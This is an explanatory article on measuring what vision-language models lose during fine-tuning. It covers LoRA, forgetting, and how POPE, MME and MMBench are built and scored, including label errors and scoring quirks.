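# Using MME, POPE, MMBench and SEED-Bench to check what a vision-language model loses in fine-tuning

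## Why a fine-tuned model is tested on tasks it was not trained for

A vision-language model (VLM), often called a multimodal large language model in papers, is a neural network that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Developers train these models on very broad data, so one model can caption a holiday photo and also read the total off a receipt. Other people then fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on a task of their own, such as telling squirrel species apart. Fine-tuning usually makes the model better at that task, but it can also make it worse at others, including some that nobody on the project thought to check.

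The usual safeguard is to run broad benchmarks on the model before and after fine-tuning. Common choices are POPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether particular objects are in a picture; MME, a wider-ranging set of yes/no questions; and MMBench and SEED-Bench, which are multiple-choice tests.

### What fine-tuning changes inside the model

Most VLMs have three parts: a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. *Keeping Yourself is Important in Downstream Tuning Multimodal Large Language Model* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes how they process an image. The vision encoder f turns the image x into a list of feature vectors, z = f(x). The connector φ maps those vectors into the space in which the language model represents words, h = φ(z). The language model then receives the image vectors and the vectors of the user's question as a single sequence and produces an answer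 one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The connector can be tiny compared with the other two parts; in LLaVA, an open VLM from 2023, it was a single matrix.

Fine-tuning adjusts the numbers, or weights, inside these parts. The training program feeds the model an image and a question from the new task, measures how unlikely the model made the correct answer, and shifts the weights so that the answer becomes likelier. In full fine-tuning every weight can move. For a large model this takes a lot of memory and leaves the user with a complete new copy for each task, which is why many people use LoRA (low-rank adaptation) instead. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze the original weight matrix W₀ and add to it the product of two thin matrices, B and A. For an input x, a layer that used to compute W₀x now computes

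h = W₀x + BAx

If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, so training changes only 65,536 numbers. B starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly as before until the first update. After training, the user can permanently add BA to W₀, and the model runs as fast as the original.

LoRA can damage a model's performance on other tasks even though it leaves the old weights unchanged, because the term BAx applies to every input, whether or not the input has anything to do with the new task. While the adapter is attached, a model tuned on images of squirrels also uses it to read receipts. A user who kept the matrices B and A separate from the old weights can remove them and get the old model back.

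Full fine-tuning makes the same problem worse, because every task uses the same weights and training can change all of them. The standard training objective does not prevent this, because it averages the error over the new examples only. If those examples include no receipts, a weight change that spoils the model's answers about receipts does not increase the loss.

Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills*, give a more specific account of how the damage spreads. Each layer of the language model adds its output to a running sum, and the final sum determines the next token:

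r_final = r_start + Σ (a_l + f_l)

Here a_l is what the attention part of layer l adds and f_l is what its feed-forward part adds. Changing one of these terms can change the total for any question. To test this, the team trained the feed-forward parts to count objects. The model then became more likely to produce numbers when captioning ordinary pictures, and its accuracy on unrelated benchmarks fell. Training only the attention projections, which mostly control where the model draws information from, taught it to count without much of that bias. Over a sequence of five new skills, attention-only training lowered scores on eight held-out benchmarks by an average of 0.6 points, compared with 23.3 points for training the whole language model.

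### Forgetting, negative transfer and the before-and-after difference

In this section, the base model is the model before the specialised training, and the tuned model is the model after it. Forgetting, which many papers call catastrophic forgetting, happens when the new training makes the model lose something the base model could do. Huang and colleagues define it purely by performance, as the tuned model scoring lower than the base model on data from the earlier training. That definition leaves open whether the ability is gone or only obstructed, and there is some reason to think it is often only obstructed. Zhu and colleagues found that scores lost while the model learned one skill partly came back when they trained it on a different one, without showing it the old material again. It is hard to see how an erased ability could return that way, but an obstruction such as a bias towards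 answering with numbers could easily fade.

Negative transfer is a looser term for harm that training on one task does to performance on another. It also has an older and narrower meaning, which can confuse anyone who looks it up. In transfer learning, engineers use data from a source task to help with a target task for which they have little data. Sometimes the source data makes the target result worse, and that is negative transfer in the original sense. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Negative Transfer*, trace its study in machine learning to 2005 and give a formula from Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*:

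negative transfer gap = (target error with the source data) − (target error without it)

A positive gap means that training with the source data hurt performance on the new task. Zhang and colleagues distinguish this from forgetting, in which the model gets worse at old tasks. The gap is the difference between two training runs, one with the source data and one without, whereas forgetting is measured by comparing one model at two points in time.

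Only the second comparison concerns the regression check, which is a simple subtraction. For each benchmark b,

Δ_b = score of the tuned model on b − score of the base model on b

A negative Δ is a loss. In *TARS* (2026), a paper on fine-grained image recognition, the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-3B scores 77.5% on MMBench before fine-tuning and 75.5% after training on a set of bird photographs, so Δ is −2.0 points. Differences from separate benchmarks cannot be added together, because MME totals can exceed a thousand while MMBench scores are percentages.

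For most projects, the training method is a poor guide to what a model loses in fine-tuning, so the loss has to be measured. *Yo'LLaVA* (2024), which adapts LLaVA-1.5 to personalised conversation, comes close to an exception because it leaves the core weights frozen. It reports an MMBench score of 0.68 before and after, with POPE down by 0.01 on each of its three parts. At the other extreme, training a VLM only on robot movements cut its POPE score from 88.87% to 0.04% in *TwinBrainVLA* (2026). Most projects fall between the two. *Industrial-Instruction* (2026), which adapts a language model to industrial reports, notes that LoRA tends to preserve more than full fine-tuning does, but that the type of data and the length of training also matter.

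### An early measurement: the EMT study

In September 2023, Zhai, Tong and colleagues introduced a test called EMT (Evaluating MulTimodality) in *Investigating the Catastrophic Forgetting in Multimodal Large Language Models*, which they describe as the first framework for studying forgetting in VLMs through image classification. They showed a VLM a picture from a classification dataset, listed the possible labels and asked for exactly one. They then used GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, to check whether the reply matched the correct label. The four datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photos in ten classes), and CIFAR-100 and *mini*Imagenet (a hundred classes each).

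One paper first compared finished vision-language models with their own vision encoders. LLaVA's 7-billion-parameter version scored 56.7% on CIFAR-10, while its encoder alone scored 95.4%. The paper calls this gap forgetting, but that overstates the result, because the encoder alone did not have to put an answer into words and the comparison is not between earlier and later states of the same model.

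The second experiment was a true before-and-after test. The team trained LLaVA further on one of the four datasets for three epochs (passes through the data) and tested it on all four after each epoch. The vision encoder stayed frozen throughout. In one version they trained only the connector. In the other they also trained the language model with LoRA. These are the accuracies for the 7-billion-parameter model when they trained only the connector, on CIFAR-100:

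| Test images | Base model | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (the training task) | 34.5% | 72.9% | 76.7% | 83.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.7% | 64.5% | 52.3% | 31.5% |
| *mini*Imagenet | 14.1% | 33.9% | 30.9% | 22.6% |
| MNIST | 57.0% | 26.2% | 28.2% | 17.9% |

The first epoch improved results on the other two photo datasets, probably because it improved the match between image features and words, but it made results on the digits worse. From the second epoch the gains shrank and the model began to hallucinate, giving labels from its training set instead of the ones it was offered. With LoRA on the language model, there was no initial improvement, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 3.3% after one epoch on CIFAR-100. A LoRA model trained on digits answered "The airplane is 8" when shown a plane from CIFAR-10.

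GPT-3.5 marked that reply wrong, although the model evidently recognised the plane. Zhai and colleagues also rescored the replies by a second method, which picks the permitted label closest in meaning to the reply, and this method accepts it as "airplane". The choice of method makes a large difference for the models trained on digits, because most of their apparent collapse lay in the form of their answers. After three epochs of LoRA, the 7-billion-parameter model's CIFAR-10 accuracy is 7.0% by the first method and 62.0% by the second, compared with 68.1% for the base model by the second method. Zhai and colleagues conclude that the overall pattern of forgetting holds under both methods, and for other pairings of training and test data it does. For example, a LoRA model trained on CIFAR-10 falls from 44.9% to 6.1% on CIFAR-100 even by the more lenient second method.

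Some of the remaining errors look more like a narrowed vocabulary than a loss of visual ability. After training on CIFAR-10, whose ten labels include "dog" but no breeds, the model labeled 95% of French bulldogs "dog".

### How four benchmarks became the usual suite

Later papers have tended to check for forgetting with general VLM benchmarks instead of image classification, and the customary four are POPE, MME, MMBench and SEED-Bench. That choice owes a good deal to a paper that was not about forgetting. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, October 2023) presented LLaVA-1.5 and compared it with other VLMs on 12 benchmarks. One of its results tables includes all four, and the only other tests in that table are a Chinese translation of MMBench and two that need GPT-4 to grade free-form answers.

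The table was meant to show that LLaVA-1.5 beat its rivals. The four benchmarks seem to have become customary because other groups copied them, without anyone arguing for them as a set. LLaVA-1.5 took little compute to train and was fully public, so other groups built on it and reused its comparisons. *SVIT* (2023) kept the architecture, changed the training data and reported most of the same benchmarks, calling MME the most popular. The *Evaluation* page of TinyLLaVA Factory, a later toolkit, directs users to LLaVA-1.5's own test files. As late as September 2026, *One Rate Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on LoRA learning rates, used LLaVA-1.5's training data and seven benchmarks, all from LLaVA-1.5's 2023 list.

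Later studies of forgetting used the same benchmarks, though rarely all of them. *Yo'LLaVA* used POPE and MMBench. *When Large Multimodal Models Confront Evolving Knowledge* (2025) used MME, MMBench and POPE, among others, and *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training* (2026) used POPE and MME alongside a text-only exam. *TARS* used MMBench alone. "The usual suite" is therefore a loose description, and researchers leave out SEED-Bench most readily.

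These four tests are still used largely because they are convenient. The scripts in LLaVA's *Evaluation* guide run POPE, MME and MMBench on one GPU each and SEED-Bench on eight. The answers are a word or a letter, so a program can mark them without a human or a paid grading model; for MMBench, the user uploads the answers to a scoring server. The guide's download includes LLaVA-1.5's own answers, so a newcomer can check that a local setup reproduces known results. *VLMEvalKit* (Duan, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes a newer open toolkit that makes testing easier still by running many benchmarks from one command. The toolkit supports more than 450 models and feeds a public leaderboard. However, the leaderboard bases its main ranking on eight benchmarks, and MMBench is the only one of the four tests among them.

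Automatic marking can be affected by how a model words its answers as well as by what it recognises. While building LLaVA-1.5 in 2023, Liu and colleagues added an instruction to the short-answer questions, asking for "a single word or phrase". The MME score rose from 1197.0 to 1323.8 with the same training images and questions. A model that gains 127 points by learning to answer briefly can presumably lose a similar number by unlearning it, even if it still recognises the same things in the picture.

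## What POPE measures about invented objects

POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) is the narrowest of the four benchmarks. It tests for object hallucination, which means saying that an object is in the image when it is not. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced the benchmark. Each question asks whether a particular object is present, such as "Is there a chair in the image?", and the model must answer yes or no.

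### How the questions are built

The standard version of POPE uses 500 photographs from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes in which annotators looked for 80 kinds of object in every picture. POPE therefore treats an object as absent if the annotators did not mark it. Each photograph comes with six questions, three about objects in the picture and three about absent ones.

Li and colleagues picked the absent objects in three ways, after looking at the mistakes models make. When four VLMs wrote captions, roughly half of the objects they invented were among the ten most common in COCO. In photographs that contained a dining table, more than half of the invented objects were among the ten that most often appear with dining tables.

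Suppose the annotators marked a laptop, a mouse, a cup and a book in a photograph of a desk. Three of these, say the laptop, the mouse and the cup, supply the "yes" questions. The "no" questions depend on the setting:

| Setting | Which absent objects it uses | Possible questions for the desk |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Any three | Giraffe, surfboard, toaster |
| Popular | The three most common in the dataset | Person, chair, car |
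| Adversarial | The three that most often appear with the objects in the photograph | Keyboard, TV, chair |

A model that mostly guesses from context will easily reject the giraffe, but it may well claim to see a keyboard.

Six questions on each of 500 images make 3,000 per setting and 9,000 across the three settings. Neuhaus and Hein point out in *RePOPE* (2025) that the 1,500 "yes" questions are the same in all three settings, so at most 6,000 of the 9,000 are different. A before-and-after comparison can therefore count the same loss three times. If a tuned model stops recognising cups, for example, it misses the same "yes" questions in each setting, and all three scores fall.

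*Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (2023) describes a larger version of POPE. It adds images from A-OKVQA and GQA, bringing the total to 27,000 questions, with 9,000 for each of the three datasets. Researchers still use it, for instance in *Beyond Attention Imbalance* (2026). A-OKVQA and GQA lack COCO's exhaustive labels, so Li and colleagues used SEEM, an automatic segmentation tool, to label the objects. When they also used SEEM to label COCO, MiniGPT-4's F1 score in the adversarial setting fell from 71.37 to 62.70, although the model had not changed. *Evidence-Calibrated Selective Decoding for Reliable Visual Question Answering* (2026) sensibly recommends that researchers state the image source and the setting with every POPE score.

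### How POPE turns answers into scores

Each answer falls into one of four groups:

- True positive (TP): the model says yes and the object is there.
- False positive (FP): the model says yes and the object is not there. This is the hallucination.
- True negative (TN): the model says no and the object is not there.
- False negative (FN): the model says no but the object is there.

POPE's five figures all come from these counts:

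accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + TN + FN)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

yes-rate = (TP + FP) / (TP + FP + TN + FN)

Precision is the share of the model's "yes" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of present objects that it finds. F1, POPE's main score, combines the two. The original paper loosely describes precision and recall as the shares of "yes" and "no" questions the model gets right, but its published numbers fit the standard definitions above.

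A model that answers yes to every question gets 1,500 true positives and 1,500 false positives. Its accuracy and precision are both 50%, its recall is 100%, and its F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 66.7%. A model that answers no to every question has the same accuracy but an F1 of zero. Answering no too often therefore lowers F1 much more than answering yes too often, and a model that ignores the image can still have an F1 in the high sixties.

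Several of the VLMs in the 2023 paper were close to that. These are its results, in percent, for the original LLaVA and for InstructBLIP, the best model it tested:

| Model | Setting | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Yes-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | Any | 50.00 | 50.00 | 100.00 | 66.67 | 100.00 |
| LLaVA | Random | 54.43 | 52.32 | 99.80 | 68.65 | 95.37 |
| LLaVA | Popular | 52.43 | 51.25 | 99.80 | 67.72 | 97.37 |
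| LLaVA | Adversarial | 50.77 | 50.39 | 99.87 | 66.98 | 99.10 |
| InstructBLIP | Random | 88.73 | 85.08 | 93.93 | 89.29 | 55.20 |
| InstructBLIP | Popular | 81.37 | 75.07 | 93.93 | 83.45 | 62.57 |
| InstructBLIP | Adversarial | 74.37 | 67.67 | 93.33 | 78.45 | 68.97 |

InstructBLIP's recall barely changes between settings because the "yes" questions are the same in each. Its precision falls by 17 points as the absent objects become more plausible.

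Precision and recall also help explain a change in F1 after fine-tuning. *The Abstraction Gap in Vision-Language Causal Reasoning* (2026) used POPE to check several VLMs after training them on causal reasoning. MiniGPT-4's recall and F1 rose, while its precision fell slightly in the popular and adversarial settings. LLaVA-CoT's precision rose, but its recall and F1 fell. The paper concludes that the training did no significant harm. The pattern suggests that MiniGPT-4 became more likely to answer yes and LLaVA-CoT less likely, which need not mean that either model got better or worse at recognizing objects.

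All of this depends on the model answering yes or no, because the scoring program looks for those words. Even a capable model can fail to do so. In *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) got valid replies from GPT-4o-mini for only 77.5% of POPE's images. A score near zero, like the one *TwinBrainVLA* reports after robot training, may be a format failure of this kind.

### From captions to yes/no questions

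Before POPE, a common measure of object hallucination was CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which dates from 2018. The model writes a caption, and a program searches it for the names of COCO objects and their synonyms. There are two versions of the score, and lower is better in both:

CHAIR_I = invented objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIR_S = captions with an invented object / all captions

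Li and colleagues objected that CHAIR scores depend too much on the wording of the prompt. LLaVA invented objects in 32.7% of its captions when asked for "a short caption" and in 62.7% when asked for "a brief description". The descriptions were longer, which gave the model more room for mistakes. In *THRONE*, Kaul, Li and colleagues (2024) point out that CHAIR's word matching counts a "toilet seat" as a chair, and that a model could get a perfect score by correctly naming one object in one picture and writing "a natural scene" for all the others.

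To show that POPE is steadier than CHAIR, Li and colleagues tested LLaVA with four wordings of the POPE question and four of the caption request. F1 averaged 67.43 with a standard deviation of 0.78, whereas CHAIR_I averaged 13.88 with a standard deviation of 3.22. The small spread in F1 is weaker evidence than it looks, because LLaVA answered yes to almost everything. Its four F1 scores, which ran from 66.67 to 68.65, are about what a model that always says yes would get, and that model's score would be the same for any wording.

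Wording can matter a great deal for other models. Augustin and colleagues tested PaliGemma, a small VLM from Google, with 11 wordings of the question on images that had already led it to a wrong answer. It wrongly answered yes 71.6% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 18.7 points, but only 31% of the time with a wording close to the one in its training data. Fine-tuning on one fixed phrasing could plausibly have a similar effect, so a good result on POPE's template may not hold for the way users ask.

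### Whether POPE predicts invented objects in descriptions

A yes/no test can substitute for reading captions only if a model's answers agree with its captions. Li and colleagues checked this with InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4. InstructBLIP answered no about 1,303 objects, and none of them appeared in its captions. MiniGPT-4 answered no about 1,445, and five of them appeared in its captions. InstructBLIP answered yes about all 664 objects that its captions mentioned, and MiniGPT-4 did so for 961 of 1,034.

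That is good agreement, but InstructBLIP was an easy case. In the paper's CHAIR tests, its captions averaged about eight words, and fewer than 3% of the objects it mentioned were invented. The results differ for longer descriptions. Kaul and colleagues asked 11 VLMs to describe 5,000 COCO images in detail. They then used three language models to check whether each description implied the presence of each of the 80 kinds of object. To guard against errors, they prompted each model with three wordings of the question and kept only unanimous answers.

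The resulting ranking of the VLMs had a correlation of 0.2 with their ranking on POPE, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Eleven models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, but such a low value makes it doubtful that POPE is a good proxy for long descriptions. In one example, a VLM correctly answered that a fruit stall had no apples or oranges, then described apples and oranges on display there.

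Individual models show the same mismatch. Between versions 1.3 and 1.5, LLaVA's F1 on POPE rose from 73.0 to 86.1, while the precision of its descriptions fell from 79.9% to 69.9%. This means about 30% of the objects it described were invented, up from 20%. Kaul and colleagues then trained LLaVA-1.5 to list the objects in a picture before describing it. This raised the precision of its descriptions to 86.1%, but its F1 on POPE rose only from 86.1 to 86.7.

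*Generate, but Verify* (Wu, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) collects results for several other methods of reducing hallucination. Ordinary LLaVA-1.5 invented at least one object in 50.0% of captions and had an F1 of 85.9 on POPE. A training method called EOS cut the share of captions with invented objects to 40.2%, while F1 barely changed, at 86.0. Another method, HALVA, cut that share to 41.4%, but F1 fell to 84.8. Anyone who relied on POPE would have concluded that HALVA made hallucination slightly worse. The opposite error, in which F1 stays steady while descriptions get worse, is more dangerous for a regression check.

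The likely reason is that a POPE question names the object and the model only has to check for it, while in a description the model chooses what to mention, and what it has already written can make it more likely to add a plausible object that isn't there. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) turned POPE into a captioning task because the method under study was meant for long text. As of November 2026, a model with a high POPE score can still often invent objects in its captions. In *When Instruction-Visual Binding Weakens* (2026), an improved LLaVA-1.5 reaches an average F1 of 87.7% on POPE, but 10.0% of the objects in its captions are invented.

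### Wrong labels and the ceiling

POPE inherits COCO's annotation errors. Neuhaus and Hein had two people check all 500 images and agree on a new label for each question, either yes, no or ambiguous. They found that 9.3% of the original "yes" labels were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of the "no" labels. COCO's annotators had marked a scooter as a motorcycle and parsley as broccoli, and had missed people in the background. The ambiguous cases included teddy bears, which are sometimes labeled as bears in COCO.

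RePOPE is the corrected version. It reverses the wrong labels and drops the ambiguous questions. Neuhaus and Hein tested 17 models on both versions, and the order changed considerably. These are some of the largest moves, averaged over the three settings:

| Model | Yes-rate on POPE | F1 on POPE (rank) | F1 on RePOPE (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 54.0% | 90.1% (1st) | 91.3% (10th) |
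| InternVL2.5-8B | 52.8% | 89.7% (4th) | 91.1% (12th) |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 43.7% | 88.7% (12th) | 94.1% (2nd) |
| PaliGemma2-3B | 41.2% | 87.4% (14th) | 92.9% (4th) |

The models that fell on RePOPE had answered "yes" more often than the models that rose. Most of POPE's wrong labels are "yes", so POPE had counted some of their hallucinations as correct. The clearest case is InternVL2.5-26B-MPO, which came last on RePOPE. It agreed with 1,439 of POPE's 1,500 "yes" labels. About 140 of the 1,500 are wrong and it disagreed with only 61, so it must have got credit for at least about 79 objects that were not there.

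The errors also limit how high a model can score on POPE. An observer who saw every picture perfectly would still lose about 140 "yes" questions and, on average, 26 "no" questions to wrong labels alone. The observer's F1 would be about 94% if they agreed with every ambiguous label, and about 89% if they disagreed with half of them. The best model in the comparison scored 90.1%, so there may be almost no room left for real improvement.

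This makes a one-point change hard to interpret. In one setting of 3,000 questions, a point of accuracy is 30 answers, and a point of F1 is roughly the same near the top of the scale. Those 30 answers could all come from questions with wrong or ambiguous "yes" labels, of which there are about 140 and 207. A tuned model that has learned to tell scooters from motorcycles would score lower as a result. Anyone who has saved the base and tuned models' answers can rescore them with RePOPE's corrected labels without rerunning either model. If a drop disappears after rescoring, it was probably not a loss of ability.

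The "no" labels need care too. Fewer of them are wrong, but good models make so few mistakes on these questions that wrong labels can account for much of the apparent error. Augustin and colleagues looked at 137 questions on which PaliGemma answered yes and POPE's label was no. The object was there in 25.5% of these cases and another 22.6% were ambiguous, so only about half of the apparent hallucinations were clearly hallucinations.

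POPE results for models released in 2026 are scarce. *When Instruction-Visual Binding Weakens*, for example, still tests LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, both from 2023. The newest models in *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) are Qwen3-VL, Gemma 3 and InternVL3, all from 2025. They answered yes to 93–99% of the POPE questions whose label is "yes", so a stronger model has little room to improve on those questions.

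### Harder tests of the same ability

Lan and colleagues found that models can often score high on POPE without using much detail from the picture. When they deleted a random 75% of the image vectors before the language model received them, the POPE accuracy of LLaVA-1.5 and a small Qwen3 model fell by only about 3%. Accuracy dropped to near chance with no image at all, so the models were using the picture, but a rough impression of it was mostly enough. Each vector may already contain information from its neighbours, which would reduce the effect of deleting some, but covering or blurring the image itself gave similar results.

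In a more direct test, the team used an image generator to replace the object named in each question with something unrelated, so the correct answer was always no. LLaVA-1.5 still answered yes 63% of the time, Gemma 3 50%, and the Qwen3-VL models between 27% and 35%. Fine-tuning that weakened a model's vision might therefore leave its POPE score almost unchanged, as long as the model could still recognise a scene such as a kitchen and guess what it contains.

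In *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (2025), Li, Zhou and colleagues, some of whom also created POPE, built POPEv2 from 500 images in COCO's training set. They covered one object in each image with a black patch and asked models whether the object was there. Most models correctly answered "no" less than 70% of the time, and the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 did so 49% of the time. Simple classifiers that read a model's internal states could tell that the object was missing about 95% of the time, even where the model's own answers were right only 81% of the time. This fits the earlier suggestion that a model can answer wrongly even when its internal states contain the right information.

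POPE also asks too few questions about absent objects. Kaul and colleagues built POPE-C, a complete version that asks about all 80 kinds of object for every image. LLaVA-1.5's precision fell from 81.9% on POPE to 58.7% on POPE-C. Part of the drop occurs because more questions about absent objects create more chances for false alarms. If a photograph contains three of the 80 objects, a model that finds all three and wrongly says yes to just 3% of the other 77 has a precision of about 56%. Still, a user who asks about many objects will encounter those false alarms.

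DASH-B goes beyond COCO's 80 objects and familiar scenes. Augustin and colleagues searched billions of web images for pictures that led a VLM to report an object that an object detector could not find. They found more than 950,000, including pictures of baobab trees that a model identified as sausages. For the benchmark, they kept pictures that also misled two other VLMs and had two people confirm that the object was absent. DASH-B covers 70 kinds of object, with about 1,300 images that lack the object and a similar number that contain it.

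The main figure to compare is the true negative rate, TN / (TN + FP), the share of absent objects that the model correctly rejects. PaliGemma2-3B scored 97.3% on POPE and 40.9% on DASH-B, and LLaVA-OneVision scored 95.8% and 60.1%. DASH-B's images were selected for being deceptive, so its rates are weak evidence of how often a model hallucinates on ordinary photographs, but they do have room to rise or fall.

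A fine-tuning experiment in the same paper shows why that is useful. Augustin and colleagues trained PaliGemma on deceptive images from their search, leaving out the ones in DASH-B. Its accuracy on DASH-B rose from 56.4% to 68.0%, while its accuracy on POPE fell from 87.2% to 86.4%. Part of the gain is expected because the training images were similar to those in DASH-B. Someone using only POPE would have seen the small loss and missed the much larger improvement on deceptive images.

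In *H-POPE*, Pham and Schott (2024) extend the test from objects to their properties, first asking whether an object is there and then asking about its colour, material or shape. In their hardest setting, the wrong property belongs to something else in the picture. For example, they ask whether a road sign is green when the green thing is a tree. InstructBLIP had the highest overall accuracy, 76.76% in the random setting, where it got 85.83% of the object questions right but only 72.22% of the property questions. The comparison covers only three models, all from 2023, so newer ones may well do better. InstructBLIP also answered yes to 55% of the object questions but only 37% of the property questions, so a model's yes-rate on POPE can't be used to predict its yes-rate on other yes/no tests.

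## What MME, MMBench and SEED-Bench measure

POPE tests only whether a model reports objects that aren't in the image. MME, MMBench and SEED-Bench each cover between 12 and 20 abilities, from counting objects to reading a diagram, so they can reveal other losses too. The three also score answers differently, which affects what a drop of a few points means.

### MME: two questions for every picture

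*MME* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) has 14 subtasks. Ten test perception, meaning what the model recognises in the picture. The other four test what the paper calls cognition, which also requires reasoning or outside knowledge.

| Subtask | Images | What the questions are about |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | 30 | Whether an object is in the picture |
| Count | 30 | How many of an object there are |
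| Position | 30 | Where an object is |
| Colour | 30 | What colour an object is |
| Text reading | 20 | Words in the picture |
| Posters | 147 | Films, from their posters |
| Celebrities | 170 | The name of an actor in a red box |
| Scenes | 200 | The kind of place |
| Landmarks | 200 | The name of a landmark |
| Artworks | 200 | Facts about a work of art |
| Commonsense (cognition) | 70 | Everyday judgements, such as whether a coat suits cold weather |
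| Calculation (cognition) | 20 | Simple sums in the picture |
| Translation (cognition) | 20 | The English meaning of Chinese text |
| Code (cognition) | 20 | What a few lines of code do |

MME has 1,187 images in total. Each has two questions, one answered yes and one answered no, and both end with "Please answer yes or no". Fu and colleagues wrote all the questions by hand. The images for the existence, count, position and colour tasks come from COCO, which is also the source of POPE's photographs, so many models have probably seen them in training. The team argues that the models will not have seen the questions.

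Every subtask has two measures. Accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly, and accuracy+ is the share of images for which it answers both questions correctly. The subtask score is the sum of the two percentages, so the maximum is 200. The maximum total is therefore 2,000 for perception and 800 for cognition.

LLaVA's result on position shows how this works. It answered 46 of the 60 questions correctly, and got both questions right for 17 of the 30 images:

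accuracy = 46 / 60 = 76.67%

accuracy+ = 17 / 30 = 56.67%

score = 76.67 + 56.67 = 133.33 (the sum before rounding)

So LLaVA got one question right for 12 images and neither right for the remaining image. In a subtask of 30 images, an image with two correct answers adds 6.67 points and an image with one adds 1.67. The first mistake on an image therefore lowers the score by 5 points, and the second lowers it by 1.67.

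This scoring penalizes models that guess. Random guessing gives an expected accuracy of 50% and accuracy+ of 25%, for a score of 75. Answering yes to everything gives 50% and 0%, for a score of 50, so that strategy helps less than it does on POPE. The early model mPLUG-Owl had exactly 50% accuracy and 0% accuracy+ on both count and position, which is what a model that always gives the same answer would get. If a tuned model drifts towards answering yes, accuracy+ will usually fall further than accuracy.

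A single MME score in a paper is often the perception total alone, which has a maximum of 2,000. Other papers add the cognition total, which raises the maximum to 2,800. LLaVA-1.5's 127-point gain from a brief-answer instruction was on the 2,000-point scale.

A low score can come from refusing to answer rather than failing to recognise something. GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model at the time, scored 0 out of 200 on celebrities because it declined to identify people. MME counts a reply as wrong if it does not begin with yes or no, so GPT-4V scored 75 points less than it would have by guessing at random. It had the best score of all 30 models on film posters, at 192.18, but came tenth on perception overall, with 1409.43. If it had matched the best celebrity score, 179.12, it would have come second.

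Fine-tuning could easily produce the same effect. Training a model to refuse to identify people could lower its MME score by more than 150 points without damaging its vision. Training that happens to remove these refusals would raise the score by a similar amount.

### MMBench: the same question in every order

MMBench's questions have two to four options. The first release, described in *MMBench* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2023), had 2,974 questions, and the April 2024 revision, v1.1, has 3,217. A comparison of the base and tuned models needs to use the same version for both, because the revision removed flawed questions as well as adding new ones.

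The benchmark sorts its questions into three levels. The top level separates perception from reasoning, the second has six groups, and the third has 20 abilities with at least 125 questions each. These are the six groups, with results on the test set for LLaVA-1.5-7B and for InternLM-XComposer2, the best model in the 2024 comparison:

| Group | Examples of abilities | LLaVA-1.5-7B | InternLM-XComposer2 |
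|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse perception | Style, scene, mood, image quality | 70.0% | 80.4% |
| Fine perception, one object | Location and counting, attributes, celebrities, text | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Fine perception, several objects | Spatial relations, comparison, actions | 57.7% | 73.0% |
| Attribute reasoning | Physical properties | 77.6% | 83.7% |
| Relation reasoning | Relations between people, relations in nature | 56.2% | 74.4% |
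| Logical reasoning | Diagrams, tables and layouts | 33.2% | 63.6% |
| Overall | | 63.4% | 78.1% |

The ability names can be misleading. For example, "object localization" includes counting, and "celebrity recognition" also includes landmarks. Checking whether a tuned model still counts well requires looking at the individual questions.

Student volunteers collected more than 80% of the questions from the internet and wrote the rest about images from public datasets. To filter the questions, the team had several language models answer each one without its picture. If more than half of the models got it right, a person checked the question and removed it if it was unsuitable. The team also had several VLMs answer each question with its picture, and if all of them got it wrong, a person checked the question for errors.

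The answers to 40% of MMBench's questions (the dev set) are public. The answers to the other 60% (the test set) are secret, so MMBench needs a scoring server. MMBench also has a Chinese version with the same questions, translated by GPT-4 and checked by people. Comparing the two versions will show whether a model that must work in both languages has become worse in only one.

MMBench's most distinctive feature is its scoring rule, CircularEval. The model answers each question as many times as there are options, and the options move round by one place each time. The question counts as correct only if every answer is correct. The paper's example is a picture of four apples, with the question of how many there are:

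| Pass | A | B | C | D | Model's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | A | Correct |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | D | Correct |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | B | Wrong |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | B | Correct |

The model chose the right number in three of the four passes, but it fails the question. A test with only the first pass would have counted its answer as correct. Because one mistake is enough to fail, the scoring program can skip the fourth pass, so CircularEval usually takes less than four times as long as a single pass.

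With four options, a random guesser passes all four rounds about once in 256 questions, or 0.4% of the time. A model that always answers "A" never passes, because the correct option is in first place only once. The rule therefore removes almost all the credit that a model can get from luck or from a preference for one letter. These are results on the dev set:

| Model | Single pass | CircularEval | Change in points |
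|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 73.7% | 62.5% | −11.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 75.8% | 67.2% | −8.6 |
| GPT-4V | 85.1% | 74.3% | −10.8 |
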